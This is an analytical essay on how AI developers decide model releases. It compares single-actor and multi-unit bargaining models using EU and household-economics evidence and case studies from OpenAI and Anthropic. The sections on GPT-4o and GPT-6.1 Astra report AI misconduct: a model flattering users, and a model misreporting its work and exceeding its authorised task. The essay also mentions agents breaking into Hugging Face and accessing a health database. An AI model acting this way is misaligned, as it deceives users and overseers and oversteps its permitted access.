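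Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, describe a similar trade-off in research on public agencies. Studying individuals makes the mechanisms clear and checkable, but the results are hard to combine into an account of how the whole agency behaves. Treating the agency as a unit hides its internal conflicts but can still explain its overall performance well. Treating a developer as a single actor might therefore be adequate for estimating how quickly it releases models over several years, but poor for predicting whether a particular model will ship in March or May.

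How centralised the company is and how its leader chooses staff also matter. Jost (2025), in *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, uses these two features to classify the ways officials influence foreign policy. If a leader decides alone and hires people with similar views, a model with several players adds little to a model with one.

For a release decision, the single-actor shortcut is reasonably safe if at least one of these conditions holds throughout the period under study:

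- One person decides, pays attention, learns what the staff know and can overrule them cheaply. Bendor and Hammond add that subordinates' private information gives them the most influence when the leader doesn't realise that anything is missing.
- The units want nearly the same release. If every ideal point lies between weeks 3.5 and 5, any efficient bargain falls in that range too, and choosing the wrong unit as the company's representative causes an error of at most a week and a half.
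- The units bargain efficiently over a convex set of options, and their relative influence doesn't change. The shortcut then works for public news and for outside changes that affect everyone, such as a rise in the cost of delay. It stops working after a reorganisation, a change of default or a discovery that only one unit knows about.
- A majority decides, the options fit on a line, and the same person stays in the middle.
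- The same unit always writes the plan, and its ideal point is close enough to the chief executive's that overruling is never worthwhile. With plain distance and a cost of three weeks, this means a gap of no more than a week and a half. The analyst should then use the drafter's preferences, not the chief executive's.

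## What do documented release decisions show?

To check these conditions against a real release, an analyst needs to know who took part, what would have happened without a decision, who held the information and what the company decided. Outsiders can piece some of this together for a few releases, most of them OpenAI's. In nearly every case, either a single sensible decision-maker or a divided company could have produced the outcome, so the analyst also needs to identify what further evidence would distinguish the two.

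### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. The company published a small version and withheld the largest because it feared misuse. It then released larger versions one at a time, ending with the full model that November.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation at Oxford, studies this "staged release" and draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. At the time, AI researchers routinely published their software for others to check and build on, so anyone at OpenAI who wanted to hold GPT-2 back was arguing for an exception. OpenAI's staff could study the full model, while outsiders could only study the released versions or try to build an equivalent themselves. Shevlane discusses an undergraduate who reproduced GPT-2 and other researchers who trained a version specifically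 for fake news. If another group publishes an equivalent model, withholding the original protects nobody, so a staged release depends on coordination with people outside the company.

A single decision-maker could have staged the release to learn about the risk. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 10% chance that people will seriously misuse a model. Releasing a harmless model is worth 1, releasing a harmful one is worth −15, and never releasing is worth 0. Publishing everything at once is then worth 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6, which is worse than never releasing. Suppose the lab can first publish a small version that does no damage itself but reveals a real danger two times out of three, and then publish the rest only if no danger appears. The chance of a harmful release falls to about 3.3%, and the plan is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, minus any loss from the delay, so the lab would stage the release even if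 everyone in it agreed about the risk.

The internal explanation is that some people at OpenAI wanted to publish, as their field expected, while others wanted to withhold, and the second group conceded each new stage. Shevlane goes beyond what he calls the obvious explanation, that labs were simply responding appropriately to real risks, and argues that the existing institutions of AI research, including its publishing customs, limited the new arrangements. Those institutions could have limited OpenAI even without internal disagreement, because a united company can also worry about its reputation among researchers.

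Plans written before the first release would be the best evidence of whether a lab staged its release to learn about misuse or because its units were bargaining. A lab that wanted to learn should have decided what kind of misuse would stop the next stage. Bargaining would be more likely if the larger versions came out when staff left or changed their minds, rather than when new evidence arrived. The effect of outside copies is less informative, because a successful copy makes withholding pointless for a single decision-maker and also weakens the people arguing for caution in a divided company.

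### The trial evidence on ChatGPT and GPT-4

A trial in Oakland in spring 2026 produced much fuller evidence. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started its competitor xAI, had sued the company for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission. Former executives and directors testified, some about releases in 2022 and 2023.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). On her account, management went ahead with the launch without giving the directors a chance to discuss it. Their authority over the chief executive had little effect, because the launch would happen unless they objected, and they couldn't object to something they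 hadn't heard about.

Executives may have thought ChatGPT too minor to report to the directors, since it added a chat window to technology much like what OpenAI already offered developers. A company whose units all shared the same aims could easily make that mistake. Alternatively, someone may have kept quiet because they expected the directors to ask for a delay. It would help to know whether directors normally heard about launches of that size beforehand, and whether they would have delayed this one, since a director can be angry about hearing late and still favour the release.

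OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review deployments. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter's summary of the dispute over Altman's leadership, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The summary says Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. NeuronFeed reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified at the trial that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it.

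Under the written rules, a model presumably stayed unreleased until the safety board approved it. But Microsoft could evidently launch GPT-4 without that approval, so a refusal or a slow review couldn't keep the model from users in India. Microsoft staff may have thought a test in one country was too small to need a review, or a Microsoft team may have expected an objection and launched anyway. Messages from before the launch could show whether they misunderstood the rule or tried to avoid it.

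The case of the three enhancements shows a problem of information. The directors relied on Altman for a fact that the safety board's records could confirm, and Toner eventually found it out. Altman may have misremembered, spoken loosely about approvals he expected soon, or overstated them because he feared interference. A record of what the safety board had told him before he briefed the directors would help distinguish these explanations. Whichever is correct, the directors had a reason to discount his next report. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Tasha McCauley, a director who voted to dismiss him in 2023, said in her deposition that she and her colleagues had come to doubt whether they could trust what he told them.

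### What did the lawyers think of GPT-4 Turbo?

OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023, less than two weeks before the directors dismissed Altman. The dispute was about whether the model needed a review by the joint safety board, and the central question was what the company's lawyers had said.

According to a press account reposted by SarkariForms, McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed that the legal department had said no review was necessary. The account also connects this claim with a launch in India. Campbell and the newsletter both associate the Indian launch with the original GPT-4, so the account may have merged two incidents.

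Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had made the same accusation in a 52-page memo to the independent directors. One section accused Altman of lying to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about the opinion of Jason Kwon, who had served as OpenAI's general counsel. Under oath in October 2025, Sutskever said that the information came from Murati and he had never asked Kwon about it. He also said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He had once believed he knew whether Altman wanted it to, but had realised his knowledge was second-hand.

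The lawyers' opinion passed from Kwon to Altman and Murati, then to Sutskever, and then to the directors through the memo. A qualified answer could easily lose its qualifications on the way. For example, if Kwon had said that the agreement with Microsoft probably didn't require a review, Altman might have repeated this as "legal says we don't need one", and a listener might have taken it as advice against having one.

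Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released the model without any safety review. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. But according to The Mendocino Voice, Schizer was assuming that Molo would prove the facts.

The lawyers' reported opinion helped determine whether the safety reviewers had to be consulted about GPT-4 Turbo, although the lawyers had no vote on whether it was safe. In the base example, when product proposes and the model otherwise stays unreleased until week 12, the release comes in week 8 if safety must consent and in week 2 if it need not. A legal opinion that no review is required would therefore bring the release forward by six weeks. The lawyers would have preferred week 6, and they might not have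 realised how much their answer could change the date.

The best single-actor explanation is that OpenAI regarded GPT-4 Turbo as an update to a model it had already reviewed, so another review would have taken time and revealed little. The internal explanation is that a chief executive who wanted an early launch falsely claimed the lawyers' backing to avoid reviewers who might have delayed it. But Murati could easily check the claim with Kwon, so a lie would probably have failed unless the chief executive expected nobody to check. This makes honest confusion somewhat more plausible, but it doesn't rule out deception.

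Three documents would do more to settle this than further testimony about anyone's character. The agreement with Microsoft should specify which models needed a review, Kwon's messages would show what he thought before the dispute began, and the safety board's log would show whether and when the board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo.

### Uneasy testers and happy users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a week later, explains in unusual detail how the company made the mistake of releasing it.

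OpenAI staff ran automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Internal experts also talked to the model, which OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". A small number of users received the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and they seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI decided to launch the update despite these doubts.

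The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Evaluations of hallucination and deception were used more to track progress than to stop a release. No deployment evaluation measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The people who sensed sycophancy in the update could only advise. OpenAI describes the choice as whether to withhold the update despite positive results, which suggests that a model with good results normally shipped and that the doubters had to justify an exception.

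A single decision-maker could have made this mistake by misunderstanding what the A/B test measured. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 5% to about 14%. Because people often enjoy flattery, a sycophantic update may do as well with users as a sound one. If so, a good A/B result should leave the estimate at 14%. But a decision-maker who believed that faulty updates succeed with users only a third as often as sound ones would lower it back to 5%, cancelling the effect of the testers' warning.

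If a sound release is worth 1 and a faulty one costs L, the company should hold the update back when L is above 6.3. With the mistaken belief, it will do so only when L is above 19. Any company with an L between these figures would launch when it shouldn't, even if all its staff agreed about how bad a faulty release would be. (These figures are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its own.)

The update used a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably contributed to the sycophancy. The A/B test also measured these ratings, among other things, so users' preference for agreeable answers could distort both the model and the test used to check it.

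OpenAI could also reverse the update, which reduces the harm from launching too early. It changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and on the Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. A company that expects to correct a fault within days has good reason to test for less time than one about to publish weights. But a fault can affect many people in even a few days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

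On the internal explanation, people with user ratings prevailed over testers who could only report that something felt wrong. Ratings are easy to put in a launch document and hard to argue with, and the testers had no comparable evidence. This could have happened without anyone putting growth above safety. The evidence of conflicting aims would be stronger if the testers had asked for a delay and the people responsible for user numbers had argued against it, but OpenAI names no individuals and describes the whole decision as something "we" did.

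Earlier updates could show whether the testers' advice influenced release decisions before April. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and if it ever held one back solely because the testers were uneasy, their advice had some influence. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch, even when they are hard to measure and the A/B tests look good. An update that worries the testers but not the executives will show whether the testers' concerns can now block a launch or are still only advice.

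The admission that testers had doubts is fairly credible, because it makes the launch look worse. There is more reason to doubt the company's account of its motives, since an honest misreading of the data is the least damaging explanation a company can give for a failed launch.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview first?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of the public. Landolt and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute had found it to be the first model to complete a simulated multi-step network intrusion. Anthropic's published summaries don't identify who decides on a release, so its units' roles in this decision are largely guesswork. Anthropic and its testers held the information about the model's abilities, and the default was presumably not to release it.

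One explanation is that Anthropic, acting as a single decision-maker, limited the release to give software defenders the head start that Landolt and colleagues calculated. Another is that a product team that wanted paying customers and a safety team that wanted no release compromised on a short list of partners. Landolt and colleagues point out that safety frameworks mostly govern whether to deploy a model, not how to release a dangerous one that clears the threshold. If Anthropic's process worked that way, safety staff might have had a formal say on the threshold but much less say in who was on the list.

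The list is evidence of why the company chose these organisations. A company that wanted to protect defenders would probably have chosen organisations that maintain widely used software, even if they were small customers, and widened access once they had fixed the flaws in that software. Mozilla fits this well, since it repaired Firefox before the public could use the model. If the list had come from a bargain with a product team, it would more likely have included big customers with little software to defend, and access might have widened when sales targets came due.

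Even without safety concerns or disagreement, a company short of computing capacity might limit an expensive model to a few users because it couldn't serve more. If that was the reason, access should have widened when new capacity arrived, whether or not the partners had finished their repairs.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, where it would handle more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September the company confirmed it had shelved the release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

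Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained publicly that the model hadn't quite met the bar for staying within its authorisation or for how it reported its work to the user. Jain also said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off", and that the bar is particularly high for models that OpenAI releases to users. In another statement, quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Jain said that OpenAI wanted development inside the company to be safe as well.

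OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Rai adds that an experimental model had accessed a database of the Australian health system. The company was still reviewing what its newer models had done during tests and had warned that it might find more incidents. Earlier in September, Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development. The timing was commercially awkward because OpenAI was about to hold its developer conference, where it has unveiled products before.

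Safety staff and the executives who approved the decision presumably knew the test results. It's less clear what would have happened if they had disagreed. If the October release had been a binding default, safety staff couldn't have stopped it by withholding consent, so either the plan must have been open to change or the chief executive must have agreed to drop it. Dropping it was probably easier than cancelling an announced launch.

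The base formula can't represent this decision, because in it testing and repairs gradually make a model safer, and the developer can't abandon the model. Suppose more testing wouldn't help, but a sound successor will be ready in twelve weeks. Each player then compares a twelve-week delay with the expected harm from releasing now. With the example's harm weights, releasing now is as bad as a delay of 7.5 weeks for product, 11.1 for the chief executive, 16.6 for legal and 36.9 for safety. Product and the chief executive would therefore release, while legal and safety would wait.

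If the tests then convince everyone that the model is twice as dangerous as they thought, all four figures double. Product's rises to 15, which is more than 12, so all four players want to shelve the model. On this single-actor explanation, the results were bad enough that it no longer mattered who was in charge. This explanation is especially plausible for Astra because the faults were also commercial problems. Customers won't want a coding agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

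The summer's incidents matter more in the internal explanation. They may have made executives more reluctant to overrule the safety staff, even if nobody came to see GPT-6.1 Astra itself as more dangerous. An executive who had just called for a slower pace would have looked insincere releasing a model that his own head of safety had failed. In the example where safety drafts the plan and the chief executive dislikes overruling it as much as missing his ideal date by three weeks, the release comes in week 7. If outside anger doubles his dislike of overruling safety, safety can get its preferred date, week 10, with the same test results and formal powers.

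To separate these explanations, one would need the product team's recommendation from before the decision. If that team also wanted to shelve the model, the results were probably decisive. It would also help to know when OpenAI set its bar. A bar set in the spring, before the break-in at Hugging Face, would suggest a settled policy, while one set in September could reflect the new balance of influence. One could also apply the September bar to models OpenAI had released earlier in the year. If several would have failed, either the company's attitude to risk had changed or its safety staff had become more powerful.

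### Whose accounts survive?

The jury in Musk's case found that he had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports, so it never decided whether the witnesses were right about Altman, including in their testimony about GPT-4 and ChatGPT. OpenAI dismissed the suit as sour grapes and an attempt to help xAI. According to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*, Musk's lawyer cited comments from eight witnesses while cross-examining Altman, so a lawyer partly selected what the public heard. The case was partly about whether Altman could be trusted, so the questions about releases mostly concerned who had told the truth and revealed very little about how long anybody wanted to test a model.

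Several witnesses had reasons to favour one side. Zilis works for Neuralink, another of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. Murati has co-founded her own AI company. Campbell had joined eleven other former employees in a brief to the court in Musk's case. But another of the twelve, Markov, had a financial reason to favour OpenAI. He told Fortune (2025) that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won.

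Statements that hurt the speaker's own side deserve extra weight. According to SarkariForms, Campbell said that xAI's approach to safety was probably worse than OpenAI's, which did not help the party that had called her. According to Khaleej Times, Murati accused Altman of telling different people opposite things, but also said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a better justification when they dismissed him. She would probably have left that out if she had only wanted to damage him.

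People who leave a company also differ from those who stay. Campbell testified that OpenAI had become more focused on products and less on research while she worked there. In 2024 it dissolved her team, which studied the risks of very advanced AI, and the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping such AI under human control. She looked for a similar job inside the company, didn't find one and left. Her testimony is good evidence that OpenAI dissolved both teams, but a colleague who moved to another team and thought the new arrangement worked better would have had less reason to join the brief, and Musk's lawyers would have had no reason to call that person.

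Companies tend to understate internal disagreement in their own accounts of releases. They usually write as "we", and can reduce a three-week argument to a sentence about weighing different considerations. The GPT-4o post is unusual in mentioning dissent at all, and OpenAI published it only after the launch had failed. If users had liked the update as much as the A/B test suggested, the testers' doubts would probably have stayed private.

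Most decisions attract neither a lawsuit nor a detailed post. Suppose a company makes 100 release decisions, 20 of which involve a serious dispute. Outsiders eventually learn about 10 of the disputes, but get a full account of only 4 of the 80 undisputed decisions. From those 14 cases, they would guess that 71% of releases involve a serious dispute, when the true share is 20%. Someone who read only the company's posts could make the opposite error and put the share near zero.

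Decisions not to release a model are even easier to miss, because outsiders see nothing happen. Ray notes that OpenAI did not confirm it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra until the Wall Street Journal had reported it. Without that report, there might have been no public sign in October that a model was missing. A company that quietly drops or delays several models a year could look more reckless than it is, since outsiders see only the models it ships.

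Even complete minutes could mislead. In the base example with the week-12 default, product can foresee safety's veto and propose week 8 straight away. The minutes would record one proposal and no objections. A reader would think the units had agreed, although the prospect of a veto had delayed the release by six weeks.

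## Which list of players should an analyst use, and how can it be tested?

An analyst who wants to predict a release in advance has no minutes or testimony to work from, only published rules, press reports and guesses about what people in each job want. A player should therefore be in the model only if leaving them out would change the prediction. The analyst can choose the players in five steps:

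1. Start with the person who holds formal authority over the release. Write down what that person would choose alone, and what happens if nobody decides.
2. Add a unit if its aims or information differ from those of the players already listed, and if it can also propose a plan, block it, delay it, supply information that changes it, or call on outside support.
3. Remove each player in turn and work out the prediction again. Drop anyone whose removal changes nothing.
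4. Split a unit if its members disagree about this particular release.
5. Repeat this for every list that fits the known facts, and report the range of predictions.

A unit counts as a player only if it meets both conditions in step 2. A policy team that wants a later release but can do none of the five things is not a player, because it can't act on that preference. A security team that could stop the launch is also not a player if it has exactly the same goals and information as the chief executive, because it would never stop a launch the chief executive wanted.

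### A worked example

In a hypothetical release with the same ideal points as the base example, the chief executive decides, product drafts the launch plan, and the model stays unreleased until week 12 if there is no agreement. Legal has to sign the plan. The company's framework describes safety's role as advisory, but former employees say the chief executive has never released a model over safety's objection.

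The chief executive alone would release in week 4. Product wants an earlier date and can propose one, so it joins the list, and the predicted release moves to week 2. Legal wants week 6 and can refuse a date, so it also qualifies, but the analyst can drop it because it would accept week 2. If the former employees are right that safety has a veto in practice, the predicted release moves to week 8.

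Now suppose the safety unit contains evaluators, who want ten weeks before release, and engineers, who build the model's filters and want seven. The engineers would accept release in week 2, because it is five weeks too early for them and week 12 is five weeks too late. The prediction therefore depends on who signs for the unit.

| Players in the model | Predicted release |
|---|---|
| Chief executive alone | Week 4 |
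| Chief executive and product, with or without legal | Week 2 |
| Chief executive, product and the filter engineers | Week 2 |
| Chief executive, product and the evaluators, with or without the engineers | Week 8 |

The analyst should report all three dates and explain what each depends on. The release comes in week 8 if the evaluators can really refuse, in week 2 if they can't, and in week 4 if the chief executive ignores the draft and decides alone. Averaging them would give about week 5, which none of the lists predicts, and would hide that the date depends on who controls the release, which is the most important thing to find out.

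Removing several players at once can make the prediction wrong. If two teams both want week 10 and both have a veto, removing either one leaves the prediction at week 8, but removing both moves it to week 2. The procedure can also eliminate the chief executive, the person it started with. Once the evaluators have a veto, the chief executive's veto makes no difference, so the chief executive matters only as someone who might overrule them.

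Which players to drop also depends on the question. Legal does not affect the release date here, but an analyst studying the effects of a new liability law has to include it.

### How simple averages beat detailed rules

Nobody seems to have tested lists of players on AI releases. The closest evidence comes from political science. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita noted in *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* (2004) that comparative tests of predictive accuracy are exceptionally rare there. The largest of the early ones is *The European Union Decides* (2006), edited by Robert Thomson and colleagues. Several research teams applied their models to the same 66 proposals for EU laws, which contained 162 disputed issues. For each issue, experts who knew the negotiations placed the national governments, the European Commission and the European Parliament on a scale from 0 to 100. They also rated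 how much each actor cared about the issue (its salience). A model's error on an issue is the distance between its prediction and the actual outcome on this scale.

Some of the models were procedural. Like the proposal and veto models of a release, they derived the outcome from the formal rules about who proposes, who votes and in what order. Others concentrated on the informal bargaining before the vote. The simplest of these, the compromise model, takes an average:

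prediction = sum of (power × salience × position) / sum of (power × salience)

*Evidence with insight* (Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, 2006), the book's closing chapter, reports that the compromise model predicted best and the procedural models worst. Among models that mixed the two approaches, those that included more procedure predicted less accurately.

Schneider and colleagues attribute this mainly to a norm of consensus. EU negotiators look for unanimity even when the rules let a majority decide, partly because they may later need the support of a country they could outvote now. When Cyprus was holding up an agreement on talks with Turkey in 2004, the French president, Jacques Chirac, reportedly told the Cypriot president, "This is not the way we do business in the EU, mon cher Tassos."

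Units in a company also have to work together again, so a product team that forces the safety team to accept the earliest date that team can tolerate may regret it at the next launch. For the example company, an average with equal power and salience gives a release after 5.5 weeks, and an analyst should at least compute it as a benchmark. But the EU result may not carry over to a company whose chief executive orders units to agree, because no EU government can order another to agree.

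The project also tested a list of players, and forecasts improved when the researchers added the Commission and the Parliament to the national governments. They treated each institution as a single actor because the experts they interviewed thought only the Council, where the governments meet, needed splitting. Nobody had checked how much this assumption affected the predictions. The data also left out proposals that the Commission withdrew or that negotiators hadn't settled in time. A similar study of AI developers would miss the models they shelved.

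### Did the averages win for the wrong reason?

An average can outperform a better theory if the data contain errors. Slapin's *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* demonstrated this with simulations of 150 issues. Slapin generated the outcomes from Romer and Rosenthal's model of a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so that model was true by construction. He then added random errors to the positions and outcomes and compared the true model with a bargaining model that behaves much like an average. With a typical error of 2 points on the 100-point scale, the statistical test always favoured the true model. With an error of 4 points it did so in 77% of the simulations, and with 8 points in fewer than 2%.

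A mistake about one player's preference changes the prediction more in a model that depends on that player alone than in an average of all the players. In the base example, if an outsider puts safety's ideal point at week 9 when it is really week 10, the veto model's prediction falls by two weeks, from week 8 to week 6. The average of the four ideal points falls by only a quarter of a week.

Leinaweaver and Thomson (2014) defended the earlier findings, arguing that Slapin's results depend on an unrealistic assumption. Even if they are right about the EU data, outsiders know far less about the preferences of a developer's safety staff than the EU experts knew about governments. A poor forecast from a veto model would therefore be weak evidence against the veto.

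Mistakes about the default can cause similar errors. In *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms*, Franchino and Mariotto (2022) compared models on 35 disputed issues in the EU's budget rules. The compromise model again did best, with an average error of about 18 points. A procedural model that took the existing law as the default had an error of 31 points, which fell to 20 when they assumed instead that failing to agree would be extremely harmful. That assumption is plausible because some of the talks took place during the debt crisis, when governments feared that failure could break up the eurozone. A developer's written default can mislead an analyst in the same way if the company has already promised customers a launch.

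How analysts describe preferences can matter more than how they read the rules. Junge and Koenig (2007) discuss earlier work in which the predictions hardly changed between competing readings of an EU procedure, but did change when the analysis used two policy dimensions instead of one. An analyst studying a release may therefore learn more by finding out whether the units are arguing about filters as well as dates than by settling a fine point in the safety framework.

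Schneider, Finke and Bailer's *Bargaining Power in the European Union* tested more bargaining models on the original 66 proposals. The best one took account of how much each actor cared about an issue. The paper also found that domestic political constraints gave governments little bargaining power. This is a reason to be careful about adding a unit to the list of players because of its outside supporters, unless there is some sign that their support affects decisions.

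### A forecaster's disputed record

Bueno de Mesquita has used game theory to forecast political decisions for decades. His original model uses three numbers for each player: position, salience and potential influence. It then calculates, for every pair of players, who would challenge whom and who would give way. Stanley Feder evaluated the model in the context of CIA work and reported that it was right about 90% of the time in more than 1,700 cases.

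Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, concedes that the meaning of this figure is unclear because most of the assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, objected that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita answered that the model and the analysts had predicted the right direction equally often, but that the model had predicted the exact outcome in about 60% of cases, twice as often as the analysts. If so, the model added precision to what the analysts already knew.

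Bueno de Mesquita's earlier model did less well on the EU data, where a simple average beat it easily. He argues that the EU is too cooperative for a model built around threats. His newer model adds a fourth number, which measures how much each player prefers holding firm to reaching an agreement. He tested both models on the same 162 issues, giving all players equal power.

| Method | Mean error, in points | Median error, in points |
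|---|---|---|
| Average position, weighted by salience | 22.5 | 14.4 |
| Bueno de Mesquita's newer model | 22.8 | 12.7 |
| Weighted median position | 28.2 | 20.0 |
| Bueno de Mesquita's original model | 30.2 | 20.5 |

On the example's twelve-week scale, an error of 22.5 points is 2.7 weeks. That is too large to distinguish a company that releases in week 4 from one that releases in week 2.

The newer model's fourth number, which measures how stubborn each player is, was missing for these issues, so Bueno de Mesquita gave every player the same value. On nine other issues for which he had the number, the model's mean error was 8.9 points, compared with 11.8 for the average. When he replaced the real values with the uniform one, the model's error on those nine issues rose to 22.2. Knowing how stubborn each player is may therefore be very valuable, but this test can't establish that, because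 it covered only nine issues and the model's own designer ran it after the outcomes were known.

In Cato Unbound's *Forecasting Tournaments Should Cast a Wider Net* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson objected that a contest among about six quantitative methods didn't give a wide enough range of rivals a chance to match the model's accuracy. In a second reply, *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), he added that peer reviewers and paying clients had long approved of forecasters whose accuracy nobody had checked. An analyst of AI releases can address these objections by publishing dated predictions for several lists of players before a launch. Fair rivals would include the simple average, the company's announced date and the guesses of people who use no model.

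### What a British child benefit has to do with it

A good forecast of the release date may not show whether a company acts as a single decision-maker, because a group can choose the same date. Economists faced this problem with families. The standard theory treated a household as one decision-maker, which implies that husband and wife pool their incomes. If £20 a week moves from the husband to the wife, the household's total income doesn't change, so its spending shouldn't either.

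Comparing families in which wives earn more with families in which they earn less isn't a good test, because a couple chooses how much each spouse works, and the tastes behind that choice may also affect what they buy. Economists needed a case in which money moved between spouses for a reason unrelated to the couple's choices.

Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, found such a case in Britain. In the late 1970s, the government replaced support that had mostly reached fathers through their pay with a cash benefit for mothers. Spending on children's clothing then rose relative to spending on men's, which contradicts the idea that couples pool their income. Later research with data on individual households found similar shifts in families with children but not among married couples without any, which makes a general change in fashion or prices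 a less likely explanation.

The matching test for a developer moves decision rights instead of money. Let z stand for everything that should matter to a single decision-maker, such as the test results, the cost of delay and rivals' plans. Let p stand for who proposes, who signs and who reports to whom. The release date x is then

one actor: x = f(z)

several players: x = f(z, p)

If p changes while z stays the same, a company that is one actor should still release on the same date. Suppose the company in the example starts requiring safety's signature instead of legal's. If product proposes and the default is week 12, the release moves from week 2 to week 8. If the chief executive was deciding alone, the release stays at week 4.

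An unchanged date is weaker evidence, because the model with several players can also predict no change, as it would if the company only abolished legal's signature. An analyst should therefore look for reorganisations where the two kinds of model disagree, and work out both predictions beforehand. The date might also stay the same because the chief executive offsets the reform, much as a husband could respond to the child benefit by contributing less to the housekeeping. For example, if safety gets a veto and the chief executive then appoints a head of safety who wants only five weeks, product can still get week 2.

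A reorganisation might also move a single actor's release date slightly by making the work more efficient. In the base example, doubling the speed of testing moves the chief executive's preferred date only from week 4 to week 3.7. A two-day shift is therefore no evidence against a single actor, but a six-week shift is hard to explain by greater efficiency.

### Why companies reorganise when they do

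The British government changed the benefit for every family at once, but a company chooses its own reorganisations, often for reasons that also affect its releases. Suppose an accident elsewhere convinces the chief executive that the harm weight should be about 25 instead of 11. The chief executive now wants eight weeks of testing and gives the safety unit a veto to make sure the company does it. An outsider who sees the release move from week 4 to week 8 after the new veto may credit the veto with a change that would have happened anyway. OpenAI's stricter rules for training runs after the Hugging Face break-in raise this problem.

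Personnel changes with a fixed timetable are more useful. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms, so one might leave on a date unrelated to any particular model. An illness or a retirement could serve the same purpose. Comparing releases shortly before and after the change leaves less time for other conditions to shift, though the choice of a successor may still reflect what leadership wants.

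An analyst can also use releases that the reorganisation didn't affect as a comparison group, as the household researchers did with couples without children. Suppose testing for major models rises from two weeks to eight after the safety unit gains a veto, while testing for small updates outside the veto rises from one week to three. If outside conditions added two weeks to both, the veto accounts for the other four weeks for major models. This estimate is wrong if outside conditions affected major models more, which is likely after a serious accident.

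The small number of releases also limits the test. If release dates vary for unrelated reasons with a standard deviation of about three weeks, then with four releases before a reorganisation and four after it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2.1 weeks. The test could detect a six-week shift but could not distinguish a two-week shift from chance.

Dated internal records would help most. Drafts of the launch plan show who proposed what and whether the date was already fixed when the safety team saw it. Review logs show whether a veto existed in practice before the company wrote it down. A written dissent gives the dissenter's ideal point directly if it includes their preferred release date. Emails that become court exhibits are useful because people usually wrote them before the lawsuit.

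With such records, an analyst could test predictions about how the release date was chosen, as well as about the date itself. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004) did this for EU negotiations in *Bargaining in the European Union*, checking whether individual actors changed their positions as the models predicted. Earlier tests had looked only at outcomes. Suppose the example company releases in week 8. If safety persuaded the chief executive, the chief executive's notes should show a preference for week 4 before the test results arrive and for week 8 afterwards. If safety used its veto, the later notes should still show a preference for week 4.
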